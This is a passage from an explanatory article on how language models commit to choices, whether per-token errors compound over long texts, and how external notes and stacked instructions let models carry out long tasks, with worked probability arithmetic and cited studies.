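Notes helped less reliably in a game where the model played a patient with a hidden illness. They raised the larger GPT-OSS model's score from 26% to 96%, but Qwen3-32B's only from 12% to 18%. Writing a choice down makes it available to later passes, but the model may still use it incorrectly.

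Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model limited to the public conversation can't answer consistently about a secret word that the conversation doesn't yet determine. If two words still fit, they may require different replies, but the model's reply probabilities depend only on the conversation and so are the same for both. The proof applies to secrets that can vary between games with identical transcripts. It doesn't apply to a model whose weights always lead it to the word "jazz", because that model doesn't need to store its choice.

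Huang and colleagues also tested whether models could think of four numbers, repeat the list, and then move and remove entries according to a routine, all without writing the numbers down. If the models followed the routine correctly, the last number left would match one they had set aside earlier. Without written steps, nine of eleven models succeeded less than 6% of the time, and the best succeeded 26% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 improved from 2.7% to 32% when it wrote out its steps, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, succeeded every time. Writing let the models choose actual numbers and keep track of each change.

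### When the text already determines the answer

Questions with a correct answer are different, because the prompt fixes the answer and the network can compute it before writing it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, had Qwen3-4B write five lines about whether a sum of four numbers was even, ending with "yes" or "no". At every token before the verdict, they compared the probabilities the model would give to each verdict if it came next:

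$$\delta = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$$

The preference counted as settled once $\delta$ favoured the eventual answer with at least 88% confidence and did not switch sides again. On average this happened 17 tokens before the verdict, which appeared at about token 43. For questions about which of two sums was larger, the preference settled 31 tokens before the verdict, about five tokens into the response. It could also settle on a wrong answer. In a version with cleaner detection of the verdict, the preference still settled before the verdict on average, but by fewer tokens.

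An early preference may not control the later text. Zhang and colleagues could shift $\delta$ by steering the hidden states, but could not reliably change the written verdict. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a related exploratory test on reasoning that mentions several candidate answers. Replacing the hidden state just before one mention strongly affected which candidate the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the replacement. The paper draws no causal conclusion, but the test shows how information about the next few words can be separate from information about the end of a text.

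### Do errors compound?

If later choices build on written text, they also build on its mistakes. A common argument, which Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace to Yann LeCun in 2023, is that this dooms long texts. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, errors are independent, and one error ruins the text, then 100 tokens succeed with probability

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

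For 1,000 tokens, the probability is about 0.00004. The arithmetic is right, so the argument depends on its assumptions.

The assumption that errors are permanent has a large effect. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes it explicitly by using a measure of error that later tokens can never reduce. Now suppose that a text on the wrong track has a chance $c$ of recovering at each token, and a text on the right track has a chance $e$ of going wrong. The probability $p_t$ of being on the right track then follows

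$$p_{t+1} = (1-e)\,p_t + c\,(1-p_t)$$

and settles at $c/(c+e)$. With $e = 0.01$ and $c = 0.1$, this is 0.91, however long the text becomes. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, prove a similar long-run limit on success for models with a limited chance of recovery.

Arbuzov and colleagues call self-correction routine, but they rely mainly on an online discussion from 2023 and give no recovery rate. By contrast, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in the text. The researchers gave the models the plan and knowledge needed for a long task, so the models only had to carry it out. The effect also occurred in larger models, but reasoning before answering reduced it.

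Errors are therefore not independent. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) approximates their growth as

$$q_t \approx \bar{q}\,(1 + c_{\text{ctx}})^{t-1}$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the failure rate after error-free text and $c_{\text{ctx}}$ is the influence of earlier errors. If both are 0.01, the failure rate reaches 2.7% at the hundredth step. The formula is a qualitative sketch that nobody has fitted to data. It also leaves the 0.37 unchanged, because a text with no errors so far has no errors to learn from. What grows is the number of further errors after the first, which makes recovery harder.

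Arbuzov and colleagues' main reply is that a few key tokens carry most of the risk, such as factual claims and logical connections. With $k$ key tokens among $n$, they write

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

By one measurement, about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. Suppose that 9 tokens in 100 each have a 10% chance of error and the others 0.11%, so that the average is still 1%. The probability that all 100 are correct is then 0.35, slightly lower than if every token had a 1% chance of error, so concentrating errors at a few tokens does not help by itself.

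A long text is more likely to succeed if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If a text of 1,000 tokens still had only nine risky ones and the rest were safe, it would succeed 39% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that key tokens become rarer in longer texts, but if they stayed at 9% of the text, the chance of success would still fall exponentially with length. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the number of key tokens and both error rates together on one benchmark. The possibility of recovering from errors is therefore the better objection to the 0.37 figure, although how much recovery helps depends on the task. In the written parity count, one slip reverses every later word until a second slip cancels it, whereas an unusual adjective may need no repair.

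### Long tasks without a complete plan

A model can complete a long task with a short planning horizon. Suppose a task consists of equal steps that each succeed with probability $p$, and errors are independent and permanent. The number of steps at which the model succeeds half the time is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues also point out that small gains in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible. The tenfold increase in task length requires more reliable steps, but no more lookahead. The same is true when task length is measured by the time a person would need. Copying figures into a spreadsheet can take a day, even though each entry can be made without thinking about the next.

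Futuhi and Sturtevant built a system that separates the two quantities. A small transformer reads one instruction from an external memory and writes new instructions, actions or both. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Given the instruction to move three disks from peg A to peg C, the transformer can replace it with three others: move the top two disks to B, move the largest to C, then move the two from B to C. Later passes break down the remaining instructions in the same way, so no single pass has to work out all seven moves.

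With its memory arranged as a stack, the system solved puzzles of up to 20 disks. A 20-disk puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, but the stack never needs to hold more than 39 pending instructions. Because the memory records what remains to be done, no hidden state has to contain the whole sequence. The transformer had learned the procedure from examples designed to teach it, so the result shows that it could execute a long plan, but not that it could discover the method.

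Most practical tasks also depend on information that is missing at the start. A coding assistant asked to repair a program might first plan to rewrite the function that reads files, then run the tests and learn from the error message that only empty files cause the failure. It would add this to its notes and plan to check for empty files instead. No forward pass could have used the error message before the test ran, so a complete plan made at the start would have been partly guesswork.

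The assistant can use tool results and revised notes to plan again from better information, while the written goal keeps its work directed at the same result. The notes can be short. In the hangman experiments, private notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as the full private reasoning. But an error in a note affects every pass that relies on it, and some actions can't be undone. Before the assistant deletes the only copy of a file, it has to consider whether a later step will need it.
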